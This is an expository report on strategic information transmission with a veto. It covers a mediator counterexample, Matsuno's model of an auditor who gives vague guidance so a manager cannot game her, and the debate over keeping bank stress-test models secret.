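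An equilibrium without refusal also exists if the proposal is a single number, such as a number of working hours, and each type either always wants more or always wants less. If no single number satisfies every type, the adviser only needs to say whether she wants more or less.

The most widely useful condition is that the proposer's own payoff from an accepted proposal doesn't depend on who accepts it. This is true of the government in the example, and of Congress when it faces a veto threat. Suppose the government works out, for each type of kidnapper, which acceptable offer is best for itself. If one kidnapper prefers another type's offer to his own, he would accept it, so that offer must be worse for the government, or the government would have made it to him.

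A type therefore only envies offers costlier than his own, so envy can't run in a circle. The government can start with the type whose offer is the most expensive, since he envies nobody, and then take the others in descending order of cost. If a type envies any of the offers already assigned, he gets the one he likes best among them. Otherwise he keeps his own. Each offer is still the cheapest possible for its group, because the group includes a type who would refuse anything cheaper.

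This argument fails if the government cares who accepts. In one variant, the government is glad to make concessions to a kidnapper with a clear cause, but not to an opportunist. If the three types are equally likely, the opportunist must randomise in every equilibrium without refusal, claiming to be political a third of the time and a mercenary otherwise. The government offers 80 units of prisoners in response to the first claim and 40 units of money in response to the second, and the opportunist values the two offers equally.

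### Three types and a mediator

Sometimes even randomising doesn't help. Forges and Renault's counterexample has three types and three possible proposals, and the proposer can also offer a lottery over the proposals. The first number in each cell is the adviser's payoff and the second is the proposer's. The adviser gets 0 by refusing.

| Adviser's type | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C |
|---|---|---|---|
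| 1 | 0, 2 | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | −2, 0 |
| 3 | −2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

Without information, the proposer can't avoid a refusal. The adviser's payoffs in each column add up to −1, so every proposal or lottery leaves at least one type worse off than refusing.

If the adviser always told the truth, the proposer would choose A for type 1, B for type 2 and C for type 3. But type 1 prefers C, type 2 prefers A and type 3 prefers B, so envy does form a cycle here.

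Partial honesty fails too. Suppose only types 1 and 2 send a certain message. The proposer's best safe response is A. Type 3 must then send another message, which the proposer will answer with B or C. If the answer is C, type 1 will never send the message that leads to A. If the answer is B, the proposer must believe that type 2 sometimes sends the second message, because he would choose C for type 3 alone. But type 2 prefers A to B and would never send it. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs, so without help some type refuses in every equilibrium, however bad that is for the proposer.

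A mediator can prevent this by passing on only part of what the adviser reveals. The adviser tells him her type in private, and he tosses a coin to choose which proposal to recommend:

- for type 1, A or C
- for type 2, A or B
- for type 3, B or C

A proposer who hears "A" knows only that the type is 1 or 2, and A is his best safe choice for that pair. If type 1 tells the truth, she gets 0 or 1 with equal chances, which averages 1/2. If she claims to be type 2, she averages 0, because she gets 0 from A and has to refuse B. Claiming to be type 3 gives her 1/2 again. No type gains by lying, and nobody refuses.

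The mediator has to keep the adviser's report secret, because a proposer who learned her exact type would go back to the proposals that made her want to lie. Secrecy may be hard to maintain in a labour dispute or a hostage negotiation, where the side that fears a refusal has a strong reason to press the mediator for more information.

### Types that can be put in order

The 2020 counterexample left open whether the problem also arises in settings closer to the Crawford–Sobel model. Sémirat and Forges (2022), in *Strategic information transmission with sender's approval*, a sequel with the same main title, show that it doesn't if there are finitely many types. In their model the proposal is a number, and for each type each side has one favourite, with the adviser's always higher than the proposer's. Preferences also satisfy single crossing, meaning that if one type likes a higher number at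 least as much as a lower one, every higher type strictly prefers the higher number. An equilibrium without refusal then always exists, as long as the proposer could satisfy each type if he knew it.

Their example is a public hospital that asks patients about earlier illnesses and allergies before proposing a treatment. Patients can refuse, and losing them harms the hospital's reputation and wastes money it has already spent. Suppose severity can be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. The hospital wants the treatment level to equal severity, but patients want 0.2 more and refuse any treatment more than 0.1 from the level they want. No single treatment would be accepted at all four severity levels.

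Sémirat and Forges prove their result with an algorithm that starts with each type in its own group. Here the hospital would offer treatments of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the smallest that each patient would accept. The patient with severity 0.3 wants 0.5, which is the next patient's treatment, so he joins that patient's group and both get 0.5. The patient with severity 0.2 wants 0.4 and is indifferent between 0.3 and 0.5, so he stays at 0.3. The patient with severity 0.1 wants 0.3, so he joins the patient with severity 0.2. The patients now need to report only whether their illness is in the milder or the more severe pair, and all of them accept what the hospital offers.

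The general proof is harder because refusing may be worth more to some types than to others. A patient with a mild illness may have a good private clinic nearby, and the hospital might have to offer him more than it offers a sicker patient. Moving a patient to another group can then put the treatments out of order, which the algorithm fixes by merging groups. The process ends because there are finitely many patients and each move puts a patient in a group with a higher treatment. But different choices during the process may lead to different groupings, and the algorithm doesn't search for the one that is best for the hospital.

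## An auditor who advises a manager and can refuse the accounts

The employer and the hospital both wanted to get the decision right, and departed from what they thought best only to keep the other side from leaving. A company's manager may instead want to report the highest value he can for an asset that rarely trades, and care about the correct value only because the auditor has to approve the accounts. She understands the accounting rules better than he does, so her advice is useful to him, but he can also use it to work out how high a value she will approve.

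Matsuno (2026), in *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, models this conflict. The auditor is a gatekeeping expert, like the engineer who has to sign a homeowner's plans. She privately learns X, the figure she considers right, and may tell the manager something about it before he proposes a report r. She then accepts or refuses the report. Her loss is (r − X)² if she accepts and a fixed t² if she refuses, so she accepts a report if and only if it is within t of X. Matsuno writes the tolerance t as πR and treats a small value as a sign of independence. The manager gets r if she accepts and 0 if she refuses. He knows t, has no information of his own about X, and can make only one proposal.

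The auditor's messages must be truthful. This assumption has some support because regulators can punish an auditor who knowingly misleads a client. She may state X exactly, give a range that contains it, or stay silent. Her ranges have sharp endpoints, so they are vague only in the sense of being coarse.

### Silence and exact advice

Suppose X is equally likely to lie anywhere from 1 to 9, and t = 1. If the auditor says nothing, every report from 2 to 8 has the same one-in-four chance of falling within 1 of X, so the manager picks the highest, 8. A higher report would lower the manager's expected payoff, because it would pass less often. A report of 8.5, for example, would pass less than a fifth of the time. The auditor refuses 8 whenever X is below 7. Her expected loss is 3/4 from these refusals plus 1/12 from the reports she accepts, or 5/6 in total. The manager's expected payoff is 2,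 a quarter of 8.

If the auditor tells the manager X, he reports X + 1, the most she will accept. Matsuno calls this gaming. Romer and Rosenthal's school superintendent does the same to voters whose preferences he knows, but the auditor has supplied the information herself. Her loss is then 1 in every state, as high as if she refused everything, and the manager's average payoff rises to 6.

Exact advice would be harmless if the auditor could commit in advance to refusing anything above X. The manager would then report X, her loss would be zero, and he would still get 5 on average. But Matsuno assumes that she can't. A report of X + 0.9 is slightly better for her than a refusal, so she will sign it, and the manager knows this.

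### Speaking only when the value is high

An auditor who doesn't use ranges can still name X in some cases and stay silent in others, so that the manager learns something from her silence. Suppose she names X whenever it is above 7. Silence then means that X is between 1 and 7, and the manager responds with 6, which the auditor accepts if X is at least 5.

She gains nothing from this, and her loss is still 5/6. When she never spoke, she got a report she liked for values between 7 and 9, and now she gets one for values between 5 and 7. The two ranges are equally likely, and when she names a value above 7, the manager exploits it. Matsuno proves that with a uniform X, no selective silence is better for her than never speaking. The manager's expected payoff rises from 2 to 3.75, because he now gets 9 on average whenever X is above 7.

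Selective silence can help the auditor when some values are more likely than others. Suppose X follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and t is still 1. If she never speaks, the manager reports 1.78, which is acceptable for values between 0.78 and 2.78, or 55 per cent of cases. If she names every value above 2.61, he can no longer hope for those values when she is silent, and he reports 1.61. That is acceptable for values between 0.61 and 2.61, which are nearer the middle of the curve and cover 60 per cent of cases. Her loss falls from 0.62 to 0.59. (Matsuno's text puts the improvement at 11 per cent, but the two losses imply only 5 or 6.)

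The auditor would like the manager to report 1 when she stays silent, since that is the peak of the curve, but she can't lower her cutoff any further. If she were meant to name every value above 2.5, the manager would respond to silence by reporting about 1.60. An auditor with X = 2.55 would then rather stay silent and accept that report than name her figure and lose 1, so she would not follow the rule.

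*Supplementary Material for The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (Matsuno, 2025) shows that, among strategies of this kind, the auditor can always do best by staying silent when X is below some cutoff and naming it when it is above. She names the high values because this weakens the manager's reason for inflating his report when she is silent. In older models of disclosure, people also keep quiet about low values, but they do so to hide bad news, whereas the auditor has no wish to hide a low X.

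### Naming a range

The auditor can guide the manager without revealing her limit by giving him only a range for X. Suppose she tells him whether X is between 1 and 2, between 2 and 5, or between 5 and 9. He reports 2, 4 and 8 respectively. In the top range he reports the same as he did when she said nothing. In the lower two, where her silence always led to a refusal, his report now often passes, so her loss falls to 7/12.

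Five equal ranges do much better. The cutoffs are 2.6, 4.2, 5.8 and 7.4, and in each range the manager reports 1 more than the lowest value. Every value in a range is within 1 of that report, so the auditor always accepts it. Her loss is 19/75, the lowest possible with any set of ranges.

| What the auditor says | Manager's report | Chance of acceptance | Auditor's loss | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
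| Nothing | 8 | 25% | 0.833 | 2 |
| Three unequal ranges | 2, 4 or 8 | 62.5% | 0.583 | 3.25 |
| Five equal ranges | 2, 3.6, 5.2, 6.8 or 8.4 | 100% | 0.253 | 5.2 |
| The exact value | X + 1 | 100% | 1 | 6 |

The manager gains from the auditor's expertise even though her advice is vague. With five ranges, he gets four fifths of what exact advice would add to his payoff. He does worse than if she said nothing only when X is between 7 and 7.4, where he gets 6.8 instead of 8. Most of his gain comes from avoiding refusals, which leave him with nothing in this model, so he would gain less if a refusal left him with something.

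The ranges still leave out some of what she knows. If the manager could commit to overstating X by only 0.2, exact advice would give him the same 5.2 on average and reduce the auditor's loss to 0.04. He can't credibly commit to that, so she has to be vague.

### When the manager gambles

Suppose the manager hears that X is between a and b, which are no more than 2t apart. His safe report is a + t, the highest that is certain to pass. If he adds a small amount e, he gains e when the report passes, but the auditor refuses it if X is within e of a. If X is uniform, the probability of refusal is e/(b − a), and he loses the whole report when it is refused.

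The gamble is therefore worthwhile only if the safe report, a + t, is smaller than the length of the range, b − a. To prevent gambling, an auditor must keep each range no longer than its safe report. Matsuno calls this the no-gambling constraint. For other distributions with a log-concave density f and cumulative distribution F, the condition is a + t ≥ [F(b) − F(a)]/f(a).

When the manager gambles in the uniform case, his best report is (b + t)/2, which depends only on the top of the range. Suppose t = 1 and he hears "0 to 1.5". His safe report is 1 and his risky one is 1.25. The risky report passes five times in six and brings him 1.04 on average, so he gambles. If he hears the equally precise message "1 to 2.5", his safe report is 2 and the formula for the risky one gives only 1.75, so he plays safe.

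The manager's extra gain from raising a report is the same at high and low values, but he loses more from a refusal when the report he could safely have made is high. The auditor can therefore use wider ranges for high values than for low ones. Even for high values, no range that guarantees acceptance can be longer than 2t, because no single report is within t of two values more than 2t apart.

The no-gambling constraint makes no difference when X runs from 1 to 9, since even the lowest of the five ranges is shorter than its safe report. It does matter when X is uniform between 0 and 6. Four ranges of 1.5 would be ideal if the manager always played safe, but he would gamble on the lowest. The auditor does best to shorten that range to run from 0 to 1 and divide the rest into three ranges of 5/3 each. Her loss is then 22/81, or 0.272. With four equal ranges and an occasional refusal in the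 lowest, it would be 0.286.

### Why good advice avoids refusals

Matsuno's main result about ranges, the maximal acceptance lemma, is that in an equilibrium that is best for the auditor, acceptance is as likely as it can be in any equilibrium. This isn't obvious, because the auditor gains nothing from acceptance as such. A report that misses X by exactly t is as bad for her as a refusal.

The proof takes a range in which the auditor sometimes refuses and splits it at the point where the refusals stop. If she says nothing, the manager reports 8 and she refuses whenever X is below 7. Suppose she instead tells him whether X is above or below 7. If it is above, he still reports 8, because his temptation to go higher depends on the top of the range, which has not moved. She therefore loses nothing by ruling out the low values. If X is below 7, he reports 6, which she can accept when X is between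 5 and 7.

That split reduces her loss from 5/6 to 2/3. A second, at 5, reduces it to 1/2, and a third, at 3, reduces it to 1/3. She then has four ranges of length 2 and never has to refuse. The same argument applies when the manager gambles. If the auditor says "0 to 1.5" and he reports 1.25, she refuses when X is below 0.25. If she splits the range at 0.25, he still reports 1.25 in the upper part, and in the lower part he reports 1, which she accepts.

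The one exception is when X can be more than t below zero. The manager gets 0 from a refusal, so he never proposes a negative report, and nothing the auditor says will bring him close enough to those values for her to accept. She may as well put them all into a single message and refuse.

In the United States, auditors approve over 99 per cent of public companies' financial statements. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Strategic Vagueness Helps Gatekeepers Offer Guidance Without Being Gamed* (2025), Matsuno's summary for a wider audience, suggests that vague guidance may be part of the reason. This is possible, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it. Exact advice, which is the worst outcome for the auditor, would also lead to universal approval. The rate would also be the same if managers received no advice but had learned from experience what their auditor will sign. To tell these explanations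 apart, researchers would need to know how close the accepted reports come to the auditor's limit, but conversations between auditors and their clients are confidential.

### How wide the ranges should be

Splitting ranges until refusals disappear leads to four ranges, but five are better. If the manager plays safe in a range of length L, his report is t too high when X is at the bottom and L − t too low when X is at the top. On average he overstates X by t − L/2, and the gap between report and value has a variance of L²/12. As with the head office's loss, the auditor's loss is the square of the average gap plus the variance:

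(t − L/2)² + L²/12 = t² − tL + L²/3

A longer range reduces the overstatement, because the manager has to allow for the lowest value in it, but it also makes his report a poorer match for the actual value. The combined loss from these two effects is smallest when L = 1.5t, where it equals t²/4. Vague advice can therefore remove at most three quarters of the loss that exact advice would cause.

| Equal ranges between 1 and 9 | Length | Average overstatement | Variance of the gap | Auditor's loss |
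|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.213 | 0.253 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.148 | 0.259 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Exact value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ranges of exactly 1.5 don't fit evenly into a stretch of 8, and five ranges come closest. The auditor could remove the average overstatement by using four, but she prefers to accept a little of it to get closer reports. The manager's payoff is 5 plus the average overstatement, so he always wants finer ranges than she does.

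When X isn't uniform, there is usually no formula for the best ranges. Matsuno finds them numerically by choosing the top range first and then treating the values below it as a smaller problem of the same kind.

The auditor's interests in this model may differ from those of people who read the accounts. If she gave exact advice, every report would be X + 1. An investor who knew this could subtract 1 and recover X, just as a chamber can work out the state from a committee's bill. With five ranges, he could learn only which range X was in. An investor who takes the accounts at face value is better off with the ranges, for the same reason the auditor is. The model counts only the distance between the report and X, so it gives no basis for deciding which kind of investor matters more.

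### Why the auditor keeps to her ranges

An auditor who knows that X is 8 should say "7.4 to 9", and the manager will report 8.4. She might prefer to say nothing, since a manager who never gets advice reports exactly 8. But once he expects to hear one of the five ranges, silence surprises him, and the equilibrium depends on how he interprets it.

Matsuno assumes that after any unexpected message, the manager supposes X is the highest value the message allows and reports t more than that. Silence would therefore lead to a report of 10, which an auditor with X = 8 would have to refuse. A truthful message always allows the true value of X, so an unexpected one leads to a report of at least X + t. The auditor then loses t², and she can't lose more than that by keeping to her ranges.

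This is the reverse of the sceptical reading that makes truthful disclosure complete for an expert with a small bias. That expert wants to be distinguished from experts with lower states, like the seller of good products in the classic case that *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) describes. No auditor wants to be distinguished from other auditors, because a manager who knows her exact value will exploit it.

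Titova and Zhang also point out that a sender of truthful messages can always reveal the whole truth, so no equilibrium can leave him worse off than full disclosure would. This guarantee does not help the auditor, because full disclosure gives her the largest possible loss.

The hopeful reading passes a standard test. It would fail if all the auditors in some range could gain by announcing that range, if the manager believed them. But if such a range existed, the auditor could have included it in her plan from the start and reduced her expected loss, so the best set of ranges must pass.

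In another equilibrium, every auditor names her exact value because the manager responds to any vaguer statement with a hopeful guess. This equilibrium fails the test. If auditors with values between 2 and 3 all said "2 to 3" and the manager believed them, he would report 3, and each of them would lose less than 1.

### If the auditor can lie

The best five ranges work only if the auditor tells the truth. An auditor with X = 2.7 should say "2.6 to 4.2", and the manager would then report 3.6, which is 0.9 too high. If she could say "1 to 2.6" instead, the manager would report 2, which is only 0.7 too low. Every auditor with a value between 2.6 and 2.8 would prefer the lower range, and the same happens just above each of the other cutoffs. The manager therefore couldn't trust the messages if they were cheap talk.

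A short calculation, which is not Matsuno's, shows how long the ranges must be if the manager plays safe in every one. An auditor exactly at a cutoff gets a report t too high if she names the upper range. She is indifferent between the two ranges only if naming the lower one gets her a report t too low. The manager's report for the lower range is t above the bottom of that range, so the cutoff must be 2t above the bottom. Every range except the top one must therefore be exactly 2t long.

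In the example, this gives the same four ranges as the repeated splitting, with cutoffs at 3, 5 and 7 and reports of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each auditor gets the report closest to her value, so none gains by lying. The lowest range is as long as its safe report, so the manager is barely willing to forgo the gamble. The auditor's loss is 1/3 and the manager's payoff is 5.

No other cheap-talk arrangement leaves the auditor better off if the manager answers each message with one definite report. If two of his reports were less than 2 apart, auditors halfway between them would be less than 1 away from both, and those below the halfway point would choose the message that leads to the lower report. The manager would then raise the higher report a little, since he could do so without risking refusal. His reports must therefore be at least 2 apart, which makes the auditor's loss at least 1/3.

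Matsuno regards the assumption of truthfulness as convenient but not crucial, because an auditor who wants the report to be close to X has only a limited reason to mislead. The paper refers to equilibria in its supplement where messages are untruthful, but vague language still guides the manager without letting him game the auditor perfectly. The four ranges fit that conclusion and also show the value of truthfulness, which reduces the auditor's loss from 0.333 to 0.253 and raises the manager's payoff from 5 to 5.2. Titova and Zhang note that having to send verifiable messages can help or hurt a sender, depending on what the two sides want. Here it helps both the auditor and the manager if they play the equilibrium that is best for the auditor.

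Even when the auditor's advice is cheap talk, it can lead to four different reports, compared with at most two bills in Matthews's model of veto threats. Both ends of the range she will accept move with the state, as they do for Shimizu's employee.

The four ranges resemble the intervals in Crawford and Sobel's model, but for a different reason. Their expert reports a range because the decision-maker wouldn't believe an exact report. When messages are truthful, the manager would believe the auditor's exact advice, but the auditor would be worse off for giving it.

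The two kinds of expert would therefore respond differently if they could prove what they said. The division manager with a bias of 0.05 would go from three words to complete disclosure, provided head office read her statements sceptically. The auditor would go only from four ranges to five, so making her statements easier to check would do little to give the company clearer guidance.

### What the manager knows beforehand

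To game the auditor, the manager has to know both X and t. Matsuno assumes that the manager knows t, but if he doesn't, exact advice may be much less dangerous. Suppose only the auditor knows t, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. A manager who learns X can be certain of acceptance only if he reports no more than X + 0.5. Since X is at least 1, the risk of losing the whole report outweighs any gain from reporting more.

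He therefore reports X + 0.5, the auditor's loss is 0.25 and his payoff is 5.5. Both do slightly better than with five ranges and a known tolerance of 1. An auditor can be exact about the accounting without doing worse if she keeps the manager uncertain about how much error she will overlook. That uncertainty would be hard to maintain with a client of many years, who has seen what she signs.

If the manager has information of his own about X, the auditor's task becomes harder. In Matsuno's supplement, the manager sees a private signal that equals X with some probability and is otherwise a random value from the same distribution. If the signal falls outside the range the auditor announces, the manager knows it is worthless. If it falls inside, he trusts it more. Suppose the signal is right 15 per cent of the time and the range covers a fifth of all values. His confidence in a signal inside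 the range rises from 15 to 47 per cent, which may tempt him to report 1 more than the signal.

The auditor can try to restrain the manager with a narrower range, but a signal that falls inside a narrow range looks even more reliable, so the manager may become more willing to gamble. In the example, if the signal is right more than 20 per cent of the time, no range guarantees acceptance when X is close to 1.

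At 15 per cent, the auditor can still rule out refusals by using six ranges that Matsuno constructs, the lowest two running only from 1 to 1.59 and from 1.59 to 2.76. Her loss is then about 0.28. If she ignores the manager's private information and keeps to the five equal ranges, she sometimes has to refuse, but her loss is slightly lower, at about 0.27. The narrower ranges give most managers more information than they need, because most have no signal inside the announced range. Maximal acceptance is therefore no longer best for her once the manager has private information.

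The manager's limit of one attempt also matters. If he could revise a refused report without penalty, he might start at 10 and come down in small steps. An auditor who signed the first report within her tolerance would then end up with X + 1 without having told him anything. She would therefore have a reason to hold out for a lower figure, and how far he came down would depend on which of them was more willing to keep negotiating. The model therefore fits best where a refusal is final, or where trying again carries a large penalty for the manager.

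## Auditor independence and the secrecy of bank stress tests

An auditor who refuses a client's accounts may lose the client and its fees. Since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, US regulators have tried to make auditors less dependent on the companies they check. In Matsuno's model, a more independent auditor has less to lose by refusing, so she tolerates a smaller gap, t, between the manager's report and the value X that she considers right. Matsuno finds that a stricter auditor usually gives more guidance, with an exception when low values are likely. She presumably does so because she would otherwise have to refuse most of what she sees.

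### How strictness changes the advice

Matsuno measures advice by the share of the manager's uncertainty that it removes. Before the auditor speaks, X has some variance. After the manager hears a range, only the variance within that range remains. The measure is

(variance of X before the advice − average variance after it) ÷ variance of X before the advice

and it runs from 0 for silence to 1 for exact advice. If X is uniform and the auditor uses N equal ranges, each range has 1/N² of the original variance, so the share removed is 1 − 1/N².

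When X lies between 1 and 9 and t = 1, her best five ranges remove 96 per cent of the variance. If t falls to 0.5, she does best with eleven ranges, which remove over 99 per cent. Her old ranges, each 1.6 wide, would be too wide to rule out refusals. Matsuno proves that with a uniform X, a stricter auditor never says less, as long as t is below the lowest possible value of X.

The exception comes from the no-gambling constraint, which says that no range can be longer than the manager's safe report. Suppose X runs from 0 to 9. For a range that starts at 0, the safe report is t, so a stricter auditor has to shorten her lowest range. If she keeps the same number of ranges, the others must get longer.

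| Auditor's tolerance t | Best ranges between 0 and 9 | Share of variance removed | Average squared gap between report and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | cutoffs at 2.5 and 5.75 | 88.4% | 1.77 |
| 2.3 | cutoffs at 2.3 and 5.65 | 88.0% | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0 to 1, then five ranges of 1.6 | 97.1% | 0.26 |

The auditor with a tolerance of 2.3 conveys slightly less information than the one with 2.5, because the two longer ranges add more uncertainty than the shorter one removes. Matsuno's simulations with bell curves show the same pattern when the average value is just below zero, but it almost disappears when the average is just above zero.

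Matsuno concludes that greater independence may lead auditors to produce less information. In this example, the loss is tiny, and the auditor reveals much more once she is strict enough to add more ranges. The accounts also improve between the first two rows, because the stricter auditor's tolerance limits how far the manager can overstate X. So a rule that makes auditors a little vaguer can still help someone who takes the accounts at face value.

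### Complex transactions

The right value is harder to predict for some transactions than for others. Matsuno models a more complex transaction as one where X has a higher variance but the same average, and asks what share of the larger uncertainty the auditor removes.

If X is uniform and well above zero, the share of variance the auditor removes tends to rise as the range of X widens. With t = 1 and X between 3 and 7, she uses three ranges and removes 89 per cent of the variance. If X could be anywhere from 1 to 9, she uses five and removes 96 per cent. Her tolerance hasn't changed, so her ranges have to stay about as long as before, and each covers a smaller part of the wider scale.

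When values cluster near zero, greater complexity has two opposed effects. Matsuno calls one of them the statistical effect. Suppose a company sells a division and will probably make a small loss. A higher variance makes large gains more likely, and the auditor uses wider ranges for large gains. She therefore removes a smaller share of the uncertainty, even if she doesn't change her ranges.

Within a range of gains, however, the higher ones also become more likely relative to the lower ones. This gives the manager more reason to inflate his report, so the auditor has to narrow the range to stop him. In the simulations with a low average, this strategic effect is the weaker one at first, so the share falls as complexity grows. At some higher levels of complexity it is the stronger effect, and the share rises again.

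With a higher average, the share rises at most levels of complexity. (Matsuno's explanation of this last result is hard to follow, since both effects, as the paper describes them there, would make the auditor's advice less informative.)

### What evidence on audits can show

Vague guidance may explain why auditors approve over 99 per cent of US public companies' accounts, but an auditor who couldn't afford to lose a client would approve almost everything too. The figure also covers only final accounts, which a manager may have revised several times after objections, whereas in the model he gets one attempt.

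Interviews can get closer to the conversations between auditors and managers. Matsuno cites Beattie, Brandt and Fearnley's 2001 book *Behind Closed Doors*, which contains case studies based on matched interviews with both groups. Such cases can show whether auditors hold back what they know and whether managers try to find the auditors' limits, but not how common this is. The people interviewed may also describe a negotiation more favourably than it went.

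In the early years of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, critics complained that auditors had stopped giving companies enough guidance on difficult accounting questions, and that financial reporting was getting worse as a result. The regulator replied that auditors were allowed to give such guidance. The reply suggests that auditors were unsure what the new law permitted, which is a simpler explanation than Matsuno's, in which independence reduces advice. In Matsuno's model, the auditor is always free to speak, and she becomes vaguer only because of how the manager would respond.

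Matsuno proposes testing the model with public data. Researchers could use restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, as an indirect sign of how much guidance the manager got. High fees for services other than the audit, or a long relationship with the client, could indicate a less independent auditor. Researchers could assess complexity with an existing measure based on companies' annual filings, or by comparing accounting standards that rely on general principles with those that set detailed rules.

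Restatements are a doubtful measure of how informative advice is, though. They reflect how far the accounts were from the right value, and in the example with X between 0 and 9, that gap shrank while the advice became vaguer. If companies with more independent auditors restated their accounts less often, this would not prove that the auditors had told them more.

The length of the relationship is also hard to interpret, because over the years a manager may learn to estimate X himself, and this private information weakens the auditor's influence regardless of her tolerance.

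A better test would use the model's most unusual prediction, that independence can reduce advice when an item's value may be close to zero. Researchers could compare such items with high-value ones in the same companies. If stricter auditors gave less guidance only on the items that may be close to worthless, fear of the regulator would be a poor explanation, since it should reduce guidance on both kinds.

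### Why a supervisor might keep its test secret

A bank supervisor's problem is similar to the auditor's. It knows how it judges a bank's risks, but it doesn't run the bank. In a stress test, it estimates how much the bank would lose in a severe recession, using models to calculate the losses on loans and securities from falling house prices or rising unemployment. Matsuno applies the auditing model by treating r as the risk a bank takes and X as the level the supervisor considers right. The bank wants more risk because risk raises returns, and perhaps also because the bank expects a government rescue if things go wrong.

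Matsuno suggests that well-judged secrecy may be one reason why most banks pass, as all 22 did in 2025. But the American test is no longer a simple veto. Michael Barr's 2025 speech as a Federal Reserve governor, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, describes how it changed. The first test, in 2009, covered 19 institutions and required ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. From 2011, the Federal Reserve could object to a bank's plans and restrict its payments to shareholders. Since 2020, a bank's loss of capital in the test has helped to set its "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it must hold. A bank that games the test now gets a smaller buffer, so the test works more like a capital requirement that rises with risk than like an auditor's refusal.

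Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, ask whether a supervisor should reveal its models. Revealing them lets banks game the test by choosing risks that the models miss. But when the models are secret, a bank that doesn't know how the test will treat a socially useful loan may refuse to make it for fear of failing.

A small example, invented for this report, shows both problems. A bank can make sound loans, make risky loans or hold safe bonds, which earn it nothing extra. If it passes the test, it gains 2 from the sound loans or 3 from the risky ones. If it fails, it loses 10. The supervisor's model is imperfect, so a bank with sound loans passes 80 per cent of the time and a bank with risky loans passes 50 per cent of the time.

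If the model is public, the bank makes risky loans whenever it sees that they will pass, which is half the time. If the model is secret, the bank expects to lose 3.5 on risky loans, so it avoids them. But it also expects to lose 0.4 on sound loans, so it makes no loans and holds bonds instead.

If the supervisor makes the test easier, it can get sound lending without revealing anything. Suppose sound loans now pass 90 per cent of the time and risky ones 70 per cent.

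| Secret model | Expected gain from sound loans | Expected gain from risky loans | Bank's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | −0.4 | −3.5 | bonds |
| Easier test | 0.8 | −0.9 | sound loans |
| Easier test, risky loans worth 6 to the bank | 0.8 | 1.2 | risky loans |

In the last row, the bank has a greater appetite for risk, and the easier test no longer deters it from making risky loans. The supervisor would do better to return to the original test and reveal only how its model treats sound loans. The bank would then make sound loans whenever it learned that they would pass, which would happen four times in five. It would still avoid risky loans, on which it would expect to lose 2, provided that it could infer nothing about how the model treats them from how it treats sound loans.

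Leitner and Williams likewise find that an easier test can solve the problem of too little lending, but that some disclosure may still be best if banks have a high appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not very costly. In an earlier version, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2017), they also find that full secrecy is not best if the supervisor is uncertain enough about the banks' characteristics. This makes sense, because a supervisor who doesn't know how cautious a bank is can't tell how much easier to make the test.

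They also find that if disclosure may only rise or only fall as the supervisor's private assessment changes, the best disclosure rule is a cutoff, with disclosure on one side and secrecy on the other. Without that restriction, the best rule is single-peaked, with disclosure first rising and then falling.

Ignorance has opposite effects in the two models. Matsuno's manager aims too high when the auditor is silent, because he has no safer project to choose and loses only the value of his report. Leitner and Williams's bank can invest in something else to avoid the risk of failing the test. Their supervisor can also set the passing standard in advance, whereas the auditor can't commit to refusing reports that she would rather accept.

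### The Federal Reserve decides to publish

Until 2018, the Federal Reserve gave only a broad description of its models. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) describes how the Federal Reserve began in 2019 to release more about certain equations and key variables, and to show how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, without revealing the models in full. Banks wanted more disclosure, and in December 2024 their trade associations sued. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that the opaque models produced volatile results. The Federal Reserve announced that it would publish the models and scenarios for comment.

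In his September 2025 speech, Barr compared full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". His main example of gaming was the "macro hedge", a short-term contract that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. Some banks bought these contracts in the late 2010s, when they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. The contracts reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but renewing them in a real downturn would have become prohibitively expensive.

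This is good evidence that banks will game a test if they can, but weaker evidence for keeping the models secret, since the banks did this before the Federal Reserve had revealed its models in full. They needed only a rough idea of the scenario, and supervisors eventually dealt with the problem by other means. Full disclosure would still allow more precise gaming, because a bank could look for assets whose risks the models underestimate.

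Barr also warned that corrections made after public comment would only lower capital requirements, because banks would object wherever a model overstated their losses and keep quiet wherever it understated them. The theory of truthful disclosure suggests that the Federal Reserve could treat silence with suspicion and look for leniency in whatever the banks don't complain about. It would then have to do much of the checking itself, and a regulator can more easily answer an objection than justify a change that nobody asked for.

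He also worried that having to consult on every change would make the models slow to adapt. He cited the official stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which became formulaic before the financial crisis and failed to capture the companies' growing risks.

Barr proposed separating the tests from capital requirements. Regulation would set the buffers directly, at 2.5 per cent for most of the banks involved and higher for the largest banks with big trading operations. The supervisor could then vary its tests freely, and the legal argument for publishing the models would no longer apply. He acknowledged that capital requirements would then reflect each bank's own risks less closely. In terms of the theory, banks would gain less from a good result and so have less reason to game the tests, which would reduce the supervisor's need for secrecy or vagueness.

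The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that had sued, rejected the plan. Its head of capital advocacy called the plan poor policy and inconsistent with the law, according to Banking Dive. The case for disclosure is that banks can plan better when they know how the test works, and that outsiders can find mistakes in the models. In a statement supporting disclosure, a Federal Reserve governor cited the staff's view that transparency would increase confidence in the test's fairness and let the public help improve the models (Federal Reserve, 2025).

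The auditing model leaves out this last benefit because it assumes the auditor always knows the right value. A supervisor's model can be wrong, and a bank with years of data on its own loans may know where the errors are. The size of the benefit depends on whether banks will report errors that help them as well as those that hurt them, and Barr gives good reasons to doubt that they will.

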